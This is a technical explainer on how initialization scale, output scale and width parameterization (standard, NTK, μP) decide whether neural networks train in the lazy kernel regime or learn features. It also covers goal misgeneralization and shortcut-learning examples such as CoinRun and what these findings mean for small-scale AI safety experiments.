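# How Parameterization and Initialization Determine When Neural Networks Learn Features, and What Follows for AI Safety Research

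## What feature learning is and why its timing matters

In feature learning, a neural network's hidden neurons come to represent properties of the data that they did not represent before training. For example, a network trained on photographs may develop neurons that respond to curves or cats, whereas the neurons of an untrained network respond arbitrarily. A network can also fit its training data without learning features, by reweighting the arbitrary responses it began with. Which of the two happens, and how soon, depends largely on settings chosen before training: the size of the initial weights, the factor that multiplies the output, and how both change as the network gets larger. This matters for AI safety because researchers often study unwanted behaviour in small networks, which take little compute to train many times over, and hope that the findings hold for large ones.

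### The linear expansion and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and a list of adjustable numbers w, called weights. It computes in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. A feature is a property of the input that hidden neurons represent.

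Training starts from random weights w₀, whose typical size is the initialization scale. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each of which moves the weights a little way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇Loss(wₜ)

The number η is the learning rate. An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because information is hidden. The output depends on the weights in a complicated way, and all the weights change at once.

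A standard simplification is to replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight changes. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but nonlinear in x. The approximation is always good for very small movements of the weights, but whether it is still good when training ends depends on the network.

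Suppose that it is. Then it is easy to work out how training on one example affects the output on another. Take a training input x′ with target y′ and loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². A single step of gradient descent on this example changes the output on any input x by

−η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀).

The function K is the tangent kernel, often called the "neural tangent kernel" or NTK. It measures how similar two inputs are by the overlap between the network's gradients on them. When K(x, x′) is large, correcting an error on x′ also changes the network's output on x, and when it is zero, the correction has no effect on x. K, the training data and the network's initial function then fully determine how the network generalizes.

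A fixed kernel implies fixed features, which in the linear approximation are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀). Training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(uᵢ · x), the entry for the output weight aᵢ is ReLU(uᵢ · x), the response of neuron i with its random initial weights uᵢ. The entries for uᵢ are aᵢx when the neuron is active and zero when it is not. Random initialization determines all of these features before training begins. If the task requires a "car detector", an example from the Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the detector must already be present at initialization, which is extremely unlikely for a function of any complexity.

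The output can change a great deal while each neuron hardly changes, because there are many neurons and their small changes add up. Suppose the hidden layer has 10,000 neurons whose outgoing weights are each about 1/100 in size, and training shifts every neuron's response by about 1/100 in whichever direction helps. Each shift changes the output by only about 1/10,000, but together they change it by about 1.

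This account comes from two papers. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers and under a suitable scaling, it is deterministic at initialization and constant throughout training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named lazy training and showed that a large enough multiplier on the output can also cause it, even without great width, in almost any model whose output starts near zero.

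### The lazy and rich regimes

Training is in the lazy regime when the tangent kernel hardly changes, so the network behaves as a model that is linear in its weights. It is in the rich regime when the kernel and the hidden representations change substantially. A network of finite width can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment from Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. A network of 200 hidden neurons is trained to match a "teacher" network of three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. Only the output scale α, a fixed number that multiplies the output, varies. With α = 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions, so the network has learned the features that generated the data. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move and never gather around those directions.

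Parity tasks show most clearly what a lazy network loses by not learning features. In these tasks, each input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few chosen bits are set. No single bit is informative by itself. For a parity of two bits, Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, reports that any fixed kernel needs on the order of d² examples to reach a given accuracy, while networks outside the kernel regime can reach it with about d. Telgarsky's own proof of the lower figure assumes an extremely wide network and a simplified form of training.

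*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) reports the harder comparison, with four relevant bits out of thirty. After 10,000 examples, the kernel method had a test error of about 1, no better than a constant guess, while an ordinary two-layer network had a test error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of thirty, and the kernel gives none of them more weight in advance. According to the theory, the kernel method would need about 800,000 examples. The trained network can instead strengthen the neurons that happen to respond to the right bits.

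Lazy training is not always worse than rich training. On smooth target functions, Ganguli and Constantinescu found that the kernel was competitive with the network, and more accurate with 5,000 examples (errors of roughly 10⁻¹¹ against 10⁻⁷). Rich training makes it possible to learn new features, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the useful one. Ganguli and Constantinescu also tried a rapidly oscillating sawtooth function that a very narrow, deep network can represent exactly, but none of their training runs recovered it once it had about five layers of folding.

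The gap is large on natural images but harder to interpret. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened version of VGG-11, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it into the lazy regime. However, the lazy version also reached only 61.0% on its training data, which they attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. They also mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. So some of the 28-point gap reflects slow fitting rather than the absence of learned features.

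Lazy networks also learn almost nothing that transfers to a later task. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, computed word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) for US cities and states. In the kernel limit the embeddings were essentially random, while in a limit that permits feature learning the cities separated from the states. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post reasonably objected that features might be combinations of neurons, which could change even if single neurons do not. The post's author agreed that a few combinations change, chiefly those aligned with the output, but held that almost all the others do not. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) supports this reply with a theorem. In the kernel limit, all the similarities between hidden representations stay constant during training, and fine-tuning a pretrained network is no different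 from fine-tuning a randomly initialized one.

### Misgeneralization and shortcut features

Here, misgeneralization means competent behaviour on new inputs that follows a rule other than the intended one. The best-known case comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

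The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same amount in training, and the agents learned the second rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses this example, and distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers set is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. The failure was partial, since the agents still reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

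Position in the level was a shortcut feature here, meaning one that predicts the training labels (or, in this case, the reward) but fails when conditions change. The term comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network had to tell stars from moons, and each shape appeared only in certain corners of the training images. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to classify those images. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this, because its images share the regularities of the training images.

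Competently pursuing the wrong goal is different from breaking down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It scored worse than an agent that does nothing, which scores about zero in this game.

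Greater skill does not necessarily help, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world behaves and one of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which is useful when judging an experiment. An agent that cannot reach a relocated coin has shown a lack of ability, whatever it seems to be aiming at. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fit a goal, not that the agent represent one internally.

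### Two practical questions

Someone who trains small networks to study such failures needs to know when the feature that causes the misgeneralization forms, and whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one.

The first question matters because there is evidence that the order in which a network acquires features affects which features it ends up with. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents in two stages to seek objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, with 3 million steps per stage, and then offered them pairs of objects to choose between. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have, and reversing the stages could change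 the final preferences considerably.

The experimenters imposed the order here by switching the goal, so the study does not show that the initialization scale has a similar effect within a single run. Still, it gives a reason to care about the onset time, the training step at which a chosen measure of feature learning first passes a stated threshold. If an early shortcut holds back the intended feature in the same way, a test at the end of training will show the outcome but miss the stage when it could still have changed. Good test performance can also arrive long after the network has fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking.

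The regime bears on both questions. A lazy small model can still misgeneralize, since its random initial responses may already carry enough information about, say, position. But it cannot form a new feature, so it cannot be used to study when features appear, and a null result is little evidence about networks that train richly. The second question has a confound. Yang and Hu proved that under standard parameterization, the common way of setting initial weights and learning rates, a stably trained network approaches the kernel limit as its width grows. Suppose a shortcut appears at width 100 but not at width 10,000 under this parameterization. The wider network is also lazier, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether size or regime caused the difference.

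Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization (μP) removes this drift by keeping feature learning equally strong as width grows. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that even under the standard rule, networks trained with large learning rates on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, keep learning features in all hidden layers at large width, whereas networks trained on squared error do not. Two studies that widen their networks by the same rule can therefore end up in different regimes because they use different losses.

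## Setting the initial weights and output scale at a fixed width

At a fixed width, changing either the initialization scale or the output scale can move a network from one regime to the other. Their effect is easiest to see in a model with only two weights, which has an exact solution.

### A model with two weights

Take f = u² − v², start both weights at the same value a, and train the output towards a target of 1 with the loss ½(f − 1)². The output starts at zero whatever a is. Let the steps of gradient descent shrink towards zero, an idealization with the name gradient flow. The weights then change at the rates

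du/dt = 2(1 − f)u and dv/dt = −2(1 − f)v.

During training, u grows at the same relative rate as v shrinks, so the product uv stays at a². The gradient of f is (2u, −2v), so the tangent kernel is K = 4(u² + v²), which starts at 8a². Training ends when u² − v² = 1. Since uv = a², the final kernel is 4√(1 + 4a⁴).

| | a = 10 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| u, start to end | 10 to 10.025 | 0.1 to 1.00005 |
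| v, start to end | 10 to 9.975 | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Kernel, start to end | 800 to 800.01 | 0.08 to 4.0008 |

With a = 10, u changes by about 0.25% and the kernel hardly changes, so training is lazy. With a = 0.1, u grows tenfold and the kernel fiftyfold, so training is rich. Both runs end with the same output. They differ because the slope of f in each weight is proportional to that weight. When the weights are large, a tiny change in them is enough to change the output by 1, and it barely affects the slopes. Small weights have to change a lot to have the same effect, so the slopes change a lot too.

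The kernel also sets the speed of training, since the error 1 − f shrinks at the rate K. With steps of ordinary size, training is stable near the solution only if the learning rate is below 2/K, which is 0.0025 for a = 10 and 0.5 for a = 0.1, so no single learning rate suits both. The limit for the small-weight run can't be calculated from its initial kernel of 0.08, which would give 25 instead of 0.5.

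### Which solution training reaches

With one input and one target, the two runs learn the same function. They no longer do when many functions fit the data. A diagonal linear network gives every input coordinate xᵢ its own pair of weights:

f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

The function is linear in x, but the weights follow the same dynamics as before. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out which coefficients β gradient flow reaches when there are fewer examples than coordinates. With a large initialization, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients). As the initialization shrinks, the solution approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values). Minimizing the L2 norm spreads the coefficients over all useful coordinates,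 whereas minimizing the L1 norm tends to concentrate them on a few.

A single training example is enough to show why. Let x = (2, 1) with target 2, so that any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits. Gradient flow multiplies each uᵢ by an exponential in xᵢ and divides vᵢ by the same amount, which gives

βᵢ = 2a² sinh(s·xᵢ),

where s is proportional to the error accumulated over training and is the same for both coordinates. With a = 10, the factor 2a² is 200, so s needs to reach only about 0.002. For such small values sinh is practically a straight line, so the coefficients are proportional to the inputs: β = (0.8, 0.4), the smallest-L2 solution. With a = 0.1, s has to become large enough for sinh to grow exponentially, and the coordinate with the larger input runs away from the other. The result is about (0.95, 0.10), and with a = 0.01 it is about (0.995, 0.010). The smallest-L1 solution is (1, 0).

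Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version. If gradient flow fits the data exactly, it reaches the fit that minimizes Σ a²q(βᵢ/a²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q is close to z²/4, which gives the L2 norm. For large z, q is close to |z| log|z|. When a is tiny, the logarithm is nearly the same for every coordinate, which leaves the L1 norm.

Woodworth and colleagues showed that a moderately large initialization already gives nearly the L2 solution, but getting close to the L1 solution can require an exponentially small one. If the example above used x = (1.1, 1), so that the two coordinates were almost equally useful, the same formula would require a to be about 10⁻¹¹ before the second coefficient fell to a hundredth of the first. A two-layer model that starts from "small" weights may therefore still be far from the rich limit. Models with three or more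 layers have the same limit but approach it much faster as the initialization shrinks.

Whether the L1 solution is better depends on the target. If only r of d coordinates matter, the L1 solution generalizes well from on the order of r log d examples, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. But in the example, a small initialization favoured the first coordinate because its input was larger, not because the target depended on it. This is one way initialization can affect the use of shortcuts.

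The same transition also occurs in ordinary networks. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after multiplying the usual initial weights by various factors. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Freezing the hidden features and training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7%. Every fully trained network classified all its training images correctly, so slow fitting cannot explain the difference, though it could partly explain the difference in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Chizat and colleagues. The usual initialization, a factor of 1, was just outside the lazy regime in these experiments.

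### Scaling the output, the labels or the weights

Chizat and colleagues multiply the network's output f by a scale α and train αf, starting from an output of zero. To change the prediction by 1, f has to change by only 1/α, so the weights move a distance of order 1/α. When α is large, this distance is short enough for the linear expansion to be accurate, and the gap between the network and its linear approximation also shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

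The learning rate has to change as well. The gradient of αf is α times that of f, so the tangent kernel is α² times as large. At an unchanged learning rate, each step would move the prediction α² times as far. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by α², which for plain gradient descent is the same as dividing the learning rate by α². Without this correction, an experiment with a large α mostly tests the effect of too high a learning rate.

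The scale α also multiplies the untrained network's output, so it helps to make that output zero at the start. One way is to subtract the network's initial function from its output. Another is to create the hidden neurons in identical pairs whose output weights have opposite signs, so that they cancel at first. Setting the output weights to zero also removes the initial output, but *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) points out that this produces a different lazy limit. The earlier layers then receive no gradient at the start, and the kernel contains only the features of the last hidden layer.

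For squared error, Chizat and colleagues also give a rough test that needs no training:

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative of f) ÷ (size of its gradient)².

Training is lazy if κ is far below 1, but it can also be lazy when κ is large. In the two-weight model, the initial error is 1, the second derivative has size 2 and the squared gradient is 8a², so κ = 1/(4a²). For a = 0.1, κ is 25. For a = 10, it is 0.0025, which matches the 0.25% by which u moved.

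If the output is α(u² − v²) and the target is y, κ becomes y/(4αa²). Only the combination αa²/y matters, so doubling the output scale, halving the labels and multiplying both initial weights by √2 all have the same effect on the regime. Shrinking the labels acts like raising the output scale because the squared error between αf and y is α² times the squared error between f and y/α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so it acts like an output scale of λ^q. A 10% increase in every weight of a ten-layer network therefore acts like an α of about 2.6. Researchers can easily change the regime by accident, for instance by standardizing regression targets in one study and not in another.

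Chizat and colleagues also tried powers of ten from α = 1 to 10⁷ on VGG-11. Test accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off, as expected once the network had become effectively linear. Below α = 1, the loss diverged at the learning rate they used throughout. The two-weight model suggests that this happened because dividing by α² corrects for the kernel at the start, but the kernel grows during rich training.

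### Where the crossover lies

The value of α that separates the regimes depends on the width n. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, studied networks whose output is α/√n times a sum over the last hidden layer, minus its initial value. They argue that the crossover is at α√n of order 1. Each hidden neuron contributes about 1/√n to the unscaled output, and with the loss divided by α², the neuron's input changes at a rate of about 1/(α√n). The time a lazy network takes to fit the data doesn't depend on α or n. Training therefore ends before the neurons have changed appreciably if α√n is much greater than 1. If it is much less than 1, they change substantially before the network can fit the data. The crossover α is thus roughly 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000.

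Their experiments support this. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, after merging the ten classes into two. They varied α over eleven orders of magnitude, with 10 to 20 random initializations per setting. After a vertical rescaling, the test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against α√n. At the predicted crossover, the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel.

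Rich training was not generally better. The fully connected networks had lower test error in the lazy regime on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST, handwritten letters and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, did better in the rich regime on CIFAR-10 and best in a narrow range between the two regimes on Fashion-MNIST. When α√n fell below about 10⁻⁴, test error rose sharply and the learned function varied widely from one initialization to another.

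The MNIST result seems to contradict Woodworth and colleagues' result, in which a fully connected network did worse in the lazy regime. But they used all 60,000 training images, ten classes, one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, while Geiger and colleagues used 10,000 images, two arbitrary groups of classes, three hidden layers and a different loss. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time in the two set-ups, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. I would not infer a network's regime from its accuracy in either case.

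### Relative scale between layers

So far all the layers have had similar initial scales, but the balance between layers matters too. Consider a single linear neuron with input weights w and output weight c, so that f(x) = c(w·x). If both layers have the same learning rate, gradient flow conserves the difference

δ = c² − ‖w‖².

The two-weight model is an example of this. Because u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), it is a chain of two weights, u + v and u − v, which start at 2a and 0. The difference between their squares is 4uv, which stays at 4a² during training, so a large a means a large imbalance.

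*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves this single-neuron model exactly. The model learns features promptly only when c and w are balanced. Its tangent kernel is c²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′). When c is large and w is small, the first term dominates and hardly changes, because nearly all the change is in w, so the network is lazy. When w is large and c is small, the output weight c quickly fits as much of the target as it can along the direction in which w already points. If that direction is wrong, w then turns slowly towards the right one, so a lazy phase precedes a delayed rich phase. The greater the imbalance, the longer the delay.

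Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with several outputs. They too found that changing the relative scale can move a network between regimes while the absolute scale stays fixed. Their solutions assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.

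When w is small and c is large, a ReLU makes a large difference because the direction of w determines which inputs activate the neuron. Because w is small, a slight change can rotate it by a large angle, so the neuron soon responds to different inputs and the kernel changes. A linear neuron has no on-off pattern, so rotating w has no comparable effect. When w is large and c is small, the ReLU neurons keep their directions and training only rescales their contributions, so training is lazy, at least at first.

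To test this, Kunin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to match a three-neuron teacher network on 100-dimensional inputs. Over 16 seeds, test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the first layer was small relative to the second. They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a standard grokking task. Shrinking the initial embeddings, which make up less than 6% of the parameters, made the transformer generalize considerably sooner. The theory covers only two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, and the evidence for deeper networks comes from a handful of experiments like the transformer one.

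So a single number for "initialization scale" doesn't fully describe a set-up, because two networks can compute the same function at the start and have the same overall scale but still be in different regimes. Learning rates that differ between layers have a similar effect, since the conserved quantity multiplies the square of each layer's weights by the other layer's learning rate.

### A sweep over output scales

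Atanasov and colleagues ran the widest test of the output scale. They start from μP and divide the output by a number γ, which they call the feature learning strength. Below, α means 1/γ, so a large γ is a small α. This α corresponds to Geiger and colleagues' α√n, so the crossover is again near 1.

They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks (which add each block's input to its output) and vision transformers on image data. They varied α from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, with two values per factor of ten. At each α, they lowered the learning rate from a very high value until training converged, then tried a range of smaller ones. Training was online, meaning every step used fresh images. These were millions of synthetic images in the style of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and heavily altered copies of photographs from TinyImageNet.

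The best learning rate did not follow a single rule. L here counts the weight matrices, and the exponents are for plain feedforward networks.

| Optimizer | Lazy side (α far above 1) | Rich side (α far below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | proportional to α⁻² | proportional to α^(−2/L) |
| Adam | proportional to α⁻¹ | proportional to α^(−1/L) |

The lazy rule for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, divides the learning rate by α². Atanasov and colleagues explain the rule for small α with a toy model in which all L weights equal w, the output is α(w^L − 1), and w starts at 1. To reach a target of 1, w has to grow to (1 + 1/α)^(1/L). The learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss. When α is large, w barely moves and the curvature stays near L²α². When α is small, w grows and the curvature at the end of training is about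 L²α^(2/L). In a network with four weight matrices, lowering α from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ therefore raises the best learning rate for SGD about tenfold. The lazy rule would raise it 10,000-fold, and training would diverge.

The exponents are different for Adam because the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient. The derivation assumes a simplified optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, but runs with Adam on a convolutional network agreed with its results.

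The loss curve also changes shape. On the lazy side, the loss starts to fall at once and declines along a smooth, fairly shallow curve. If the learning rate is slightly too high, the loss may rise sharply before converging, which researchers call a catapult. On the rich side, under SGD, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops, sometimes in several steps. A vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet also showed these steps. The hidden representations already change during the plateau. Atanasov and colleagues measured a growing match between the last hidden layer and the labels before the loss fell. The plateau lengthens as α shrinks, so below some α, a network with more than two weight matrices cannot learn within a given number of steps at any stable learning rate.

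Given enough steps, small values of α matched or beat α = 1, but reducing α beyond a certain point brought little further gain. Networks with different small values of α also learned similar functions and reached similar losses. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance suffered at very small scales. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the difference to online training, which removes the overfitting that can build up when a network sees the same examples repeatedly. Many small safety experiments repeat their data for many epochs, so the results of Geiger and colleagues may be more relevant to them.

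### Choosing a scale

To study how features form, I would start at α√n ≈ 1, or at α = 1 under μP, and then try values ten and a hundred times larger and smaller, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Without that tuning, a difference between two scales may only reflect how well the learning rate suited each one. The standard initialization is a reasonable first guess at ordinary widths, but it was close to the lazy boundary in Woodworth and colleagues' experiments, and a modest change in label size or layer balance could push a network across that boundary.

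A small scale is preferable when the target depends on a few directions in the data and examples are scarce, or when the goal is to observe new features forming. However, it slows training and narrows the range of workable learning rates. A large scale makes training fast and more predictable, and can improve accuracy in small fully connected networks. It is also useful as a control, because if a failure still occurs when the features cannot change, learning new features was not necessary for it.

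The output scale α is probably too large for a feature-learning study if the network does no better than one in which only the output layer is trained. It is also probably too large if raising α tenfold and cutting the SGD learning rate a hundredfold leaves the loss curve unchanged. For a lazy control, Atanasov and colleagues found that α = 100 to 1,000 was sufficient. Above about 1,000, the weight updates became too small for 32-bit arithmetic to be reliable, and they had to switch to 64-bit.

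The scale may be too small if the loss is still on its first plateau when the compute budget runs out, if results vary much more across seeds than they do at a scale ten times larger, or if training diverges as soon as the loss begins to fall, at a learning rate that was stable on the plateau. A learning rate that is too low can also keep the loss flat. Raising the rate until training becomes unstable should distinguish the two causes. If the loss stays flat at every stable rate, the remedy is a larger scale or a longer run.

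## Scaling the settings as the network gets wider or deeper

The crossover output scale shrinks as the width grows, so comparing networks of different sizes requires a parameterization, a rule for how the settings change with size. Many such rules keep training stable at any width. They differ mainly in how much the hidden representations change.

### The one free choice

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives this result from a linear network with three weight matrices:

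h₁ = g₁W₁x, h₂ = g₂W₂h₁, f = g₃W₃h₂.

Both hidden layers have n neurons, while the input and output have fixed sizes. Training adjusts the matrices W, whose entries start as random numbers of typical size σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. The multipliers g stay fixed. Raising a layer's g and lowering its σ by the same factor leaves the initial function unchanged but makes the layer train faster, so the multipliers can replace separate learning rates for each layer, and the global learning rate can stay at 1.

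In the forward pass, each neuron in h₂ adds up n terms of size g₂σ₂ with random signs. Most of these cancel, leaving a total of about g₂σ₂√n. To keep this total at order 1 at every width, g₂σ₂ must shrink as 1/√n. The vector h₂ then has n entries of order 1, so its length ‖h₂‖ is about √n. The output has size g₃σ₃√n, which may shrink with width but must not grow.

For the backward pass, let eₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hₗ (with h₀ = x and h₃ = f). One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

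ΔWₗ = −gₗ eₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ.

On the same input, this weight change shifts the layer's output by

gₗ ΔWₗ hₗ₋₁ = −gₗ² ‖hₗ₋₁‖² eₗ.

The weight change lines up with the input that caused it, so the n terms don't cancel and their sum is of order n, rather than the order √n that random weights give. This is why settings that look safe at initialization can fail after one step.

The full change in a layer also includes the effect of the layers before it:

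Δhₗ = gₗΔWₗhₗ₋₁ + gₗWₗΔhₗ₋₁ + gₗΔWₗΔhₗ₋₁.

The last term is negligible in the first step. Karkada then sets three criteria for good training, in which "~" means "changes with width at the same rate as":

- The output changes by an amount that does not depend on width: ‖Δf‖ ~ 1.
- The change in each representation helps to reduce the loss: |eₗ · Δhₗ| ~ 1.
- Each layer's own weight change contributes appreciably: ‖gₗΔWₗhₗ₋₁‖ ~ ‖Δhₗ‖.

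If each layer contributes appreciably, Δhₗ points mostly along eₗ, and the condition on the loss becomes ‖eₗ‖·‖Δhₗ‖ ~ 1. Substituting this into the formula for the shift gives gₗ ~ ‖Δhₗ‖/‖hₗ₋₁‖. For the middle layer, g₂ ~ ‖Δh₂‖/√n, so the forward pass requires σ₂ ~ 1/‖Δh₂‖. For the output layer, g₃ ~ 1/√n. Passing the gradient backwards shows that both hidden layers change by the same amount, ‖Δh‖, and that σ₁ and σ₃ are also about 1/‖Δh‖.

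Everything now depends on ‖Δh‖, which has a limited range. The initial output has size 1/‖Δh‖, so ‖Δh‖ cannot fall below order 1 without the output growing with width. If ‖Δh‖ exceeded √n, the changed weights would magnify the gradients in the next backward pass and destabilize training. Hence

‖Δh‖ ~ nʳ, with r between 0 and 1/2.

Training is lazy at r = 0, and r = 1/2 gives μP. Since ‖h‖ is about √n, the relative change in the activations is n^(r − 1/2). The table gives this change up to a constant factor that depends on the task and the learning rate.

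| | Width 256 | Width 4,096 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (lazy) | 6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| r = 1/4 | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| r = 1/2 (μP) | order 1 | order 1 | order 1 |

Only μP avoids the lazy regime in the limit of infinite width. Under the "lazy" scaling, training changes the activations by a constant divided by the square root of the width. At width 256, that constant matters as much as the exponent on the width, since a constant of 5 would give a change of about 30%. A small network can therefore learn features under a rule that would make a large one lazy.

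The derivation assumes one training example and no nonlinearity, and it covers only the first steps of training. To test it outside these conditions, Karkada trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Training went well for r between 0 and 1/2. Outside that range it diverged or became very slow, and the problem was worse in wider networks.

Starting from the lazy end, one can also reach any chosen r by multiplying the output by a scale α = n⁻ʳ and the learning rate by n²ʳ. At the μP end, α = 1/√n, which is the crossover that Geiger and colleagues found. An experiment that keeps α fixed therefore drifts towards lazy training as the width grows. μP keeps α√n the same at every width but doesn't set its value, so a μP network can still be lazy if that value is large.

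### The rules layer by layer

Standard parameterization does not lie on this scale at all. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why with a linear network that has one hidden layer and a single input number, f(x) = (v · u)x. The input weights u have variance 1 and the output weights v have variance 1/n. A gradient step with learning rate η moves v along u and u along v, so the output changes by roughly

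η θ (u · u + v · v) x,

where θ depends on the error and is of order 1. At width 4,096, u · u is about 4,096 and v · v is about 1. With η = 1, the output would jump by thousands. Dividing η by n prevents the jump, but then the term v · v, which comes from training the input weights, contributes only about 1/4,096. The output weights do nearly all the learning, and the hidden layer hardly moves. This is the kernel limit that Yang and Hu proved for standard parameterization, although large learning rates with cross-entropy loss can keep real networks out of it.

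μP gives v a variance of 1/n², so v · v is about 1/n. It also multiplies the learning rate of u by n and divides that of v by n. Both terms are then of order 1.

The next table gives the rules for the common parameterizations. Each cell lists the values for the input, hidden and output weights, in that order. The values show only the dependence on width, so an entry of 1 stays fixed as the network gets wider. The multiplier is the factor applied to the layer's output.

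| | Initial variance | Multiplier | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SP) | 1, 1/n, 1/n | 1, 1, 1 | the same for all, at most 1/n | the same for all, at most 1/n |
| NTK | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1, 1 | 1/√n, 1/n, 1/√n |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1, none, 1 | 1, none, 1/n | n, none, n | 1, none, 1 |
| μP | 1, 1/n, 1/n² | 1, 1, 1 | n, 1, 1/n | 1, 1/n, 1/n |

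The SP row gives the limits that stability requires at large width. In practice, people usually tune a single number and don't adjust it for width.

The Adam column differs because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step. In a hidden layer, n such changes align with the layer's input, so a neuron's preactivation shifts by about ηn times the multiplier. μP keeps this shift at order 1, which gives η ~ 1/n. The NTK parameterization has a multiplier of 1/√n and a shift of 1/√n, which also gives η ~ 1/n. Its weights are √n times larger, however, so the same step changes them proportionally less. *Tensor Programs IVb* proved that wide networks still divide into lazy and feature-learning limits under Adam and similar optimizers. With these optimizers, the lazy limit is a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel method.

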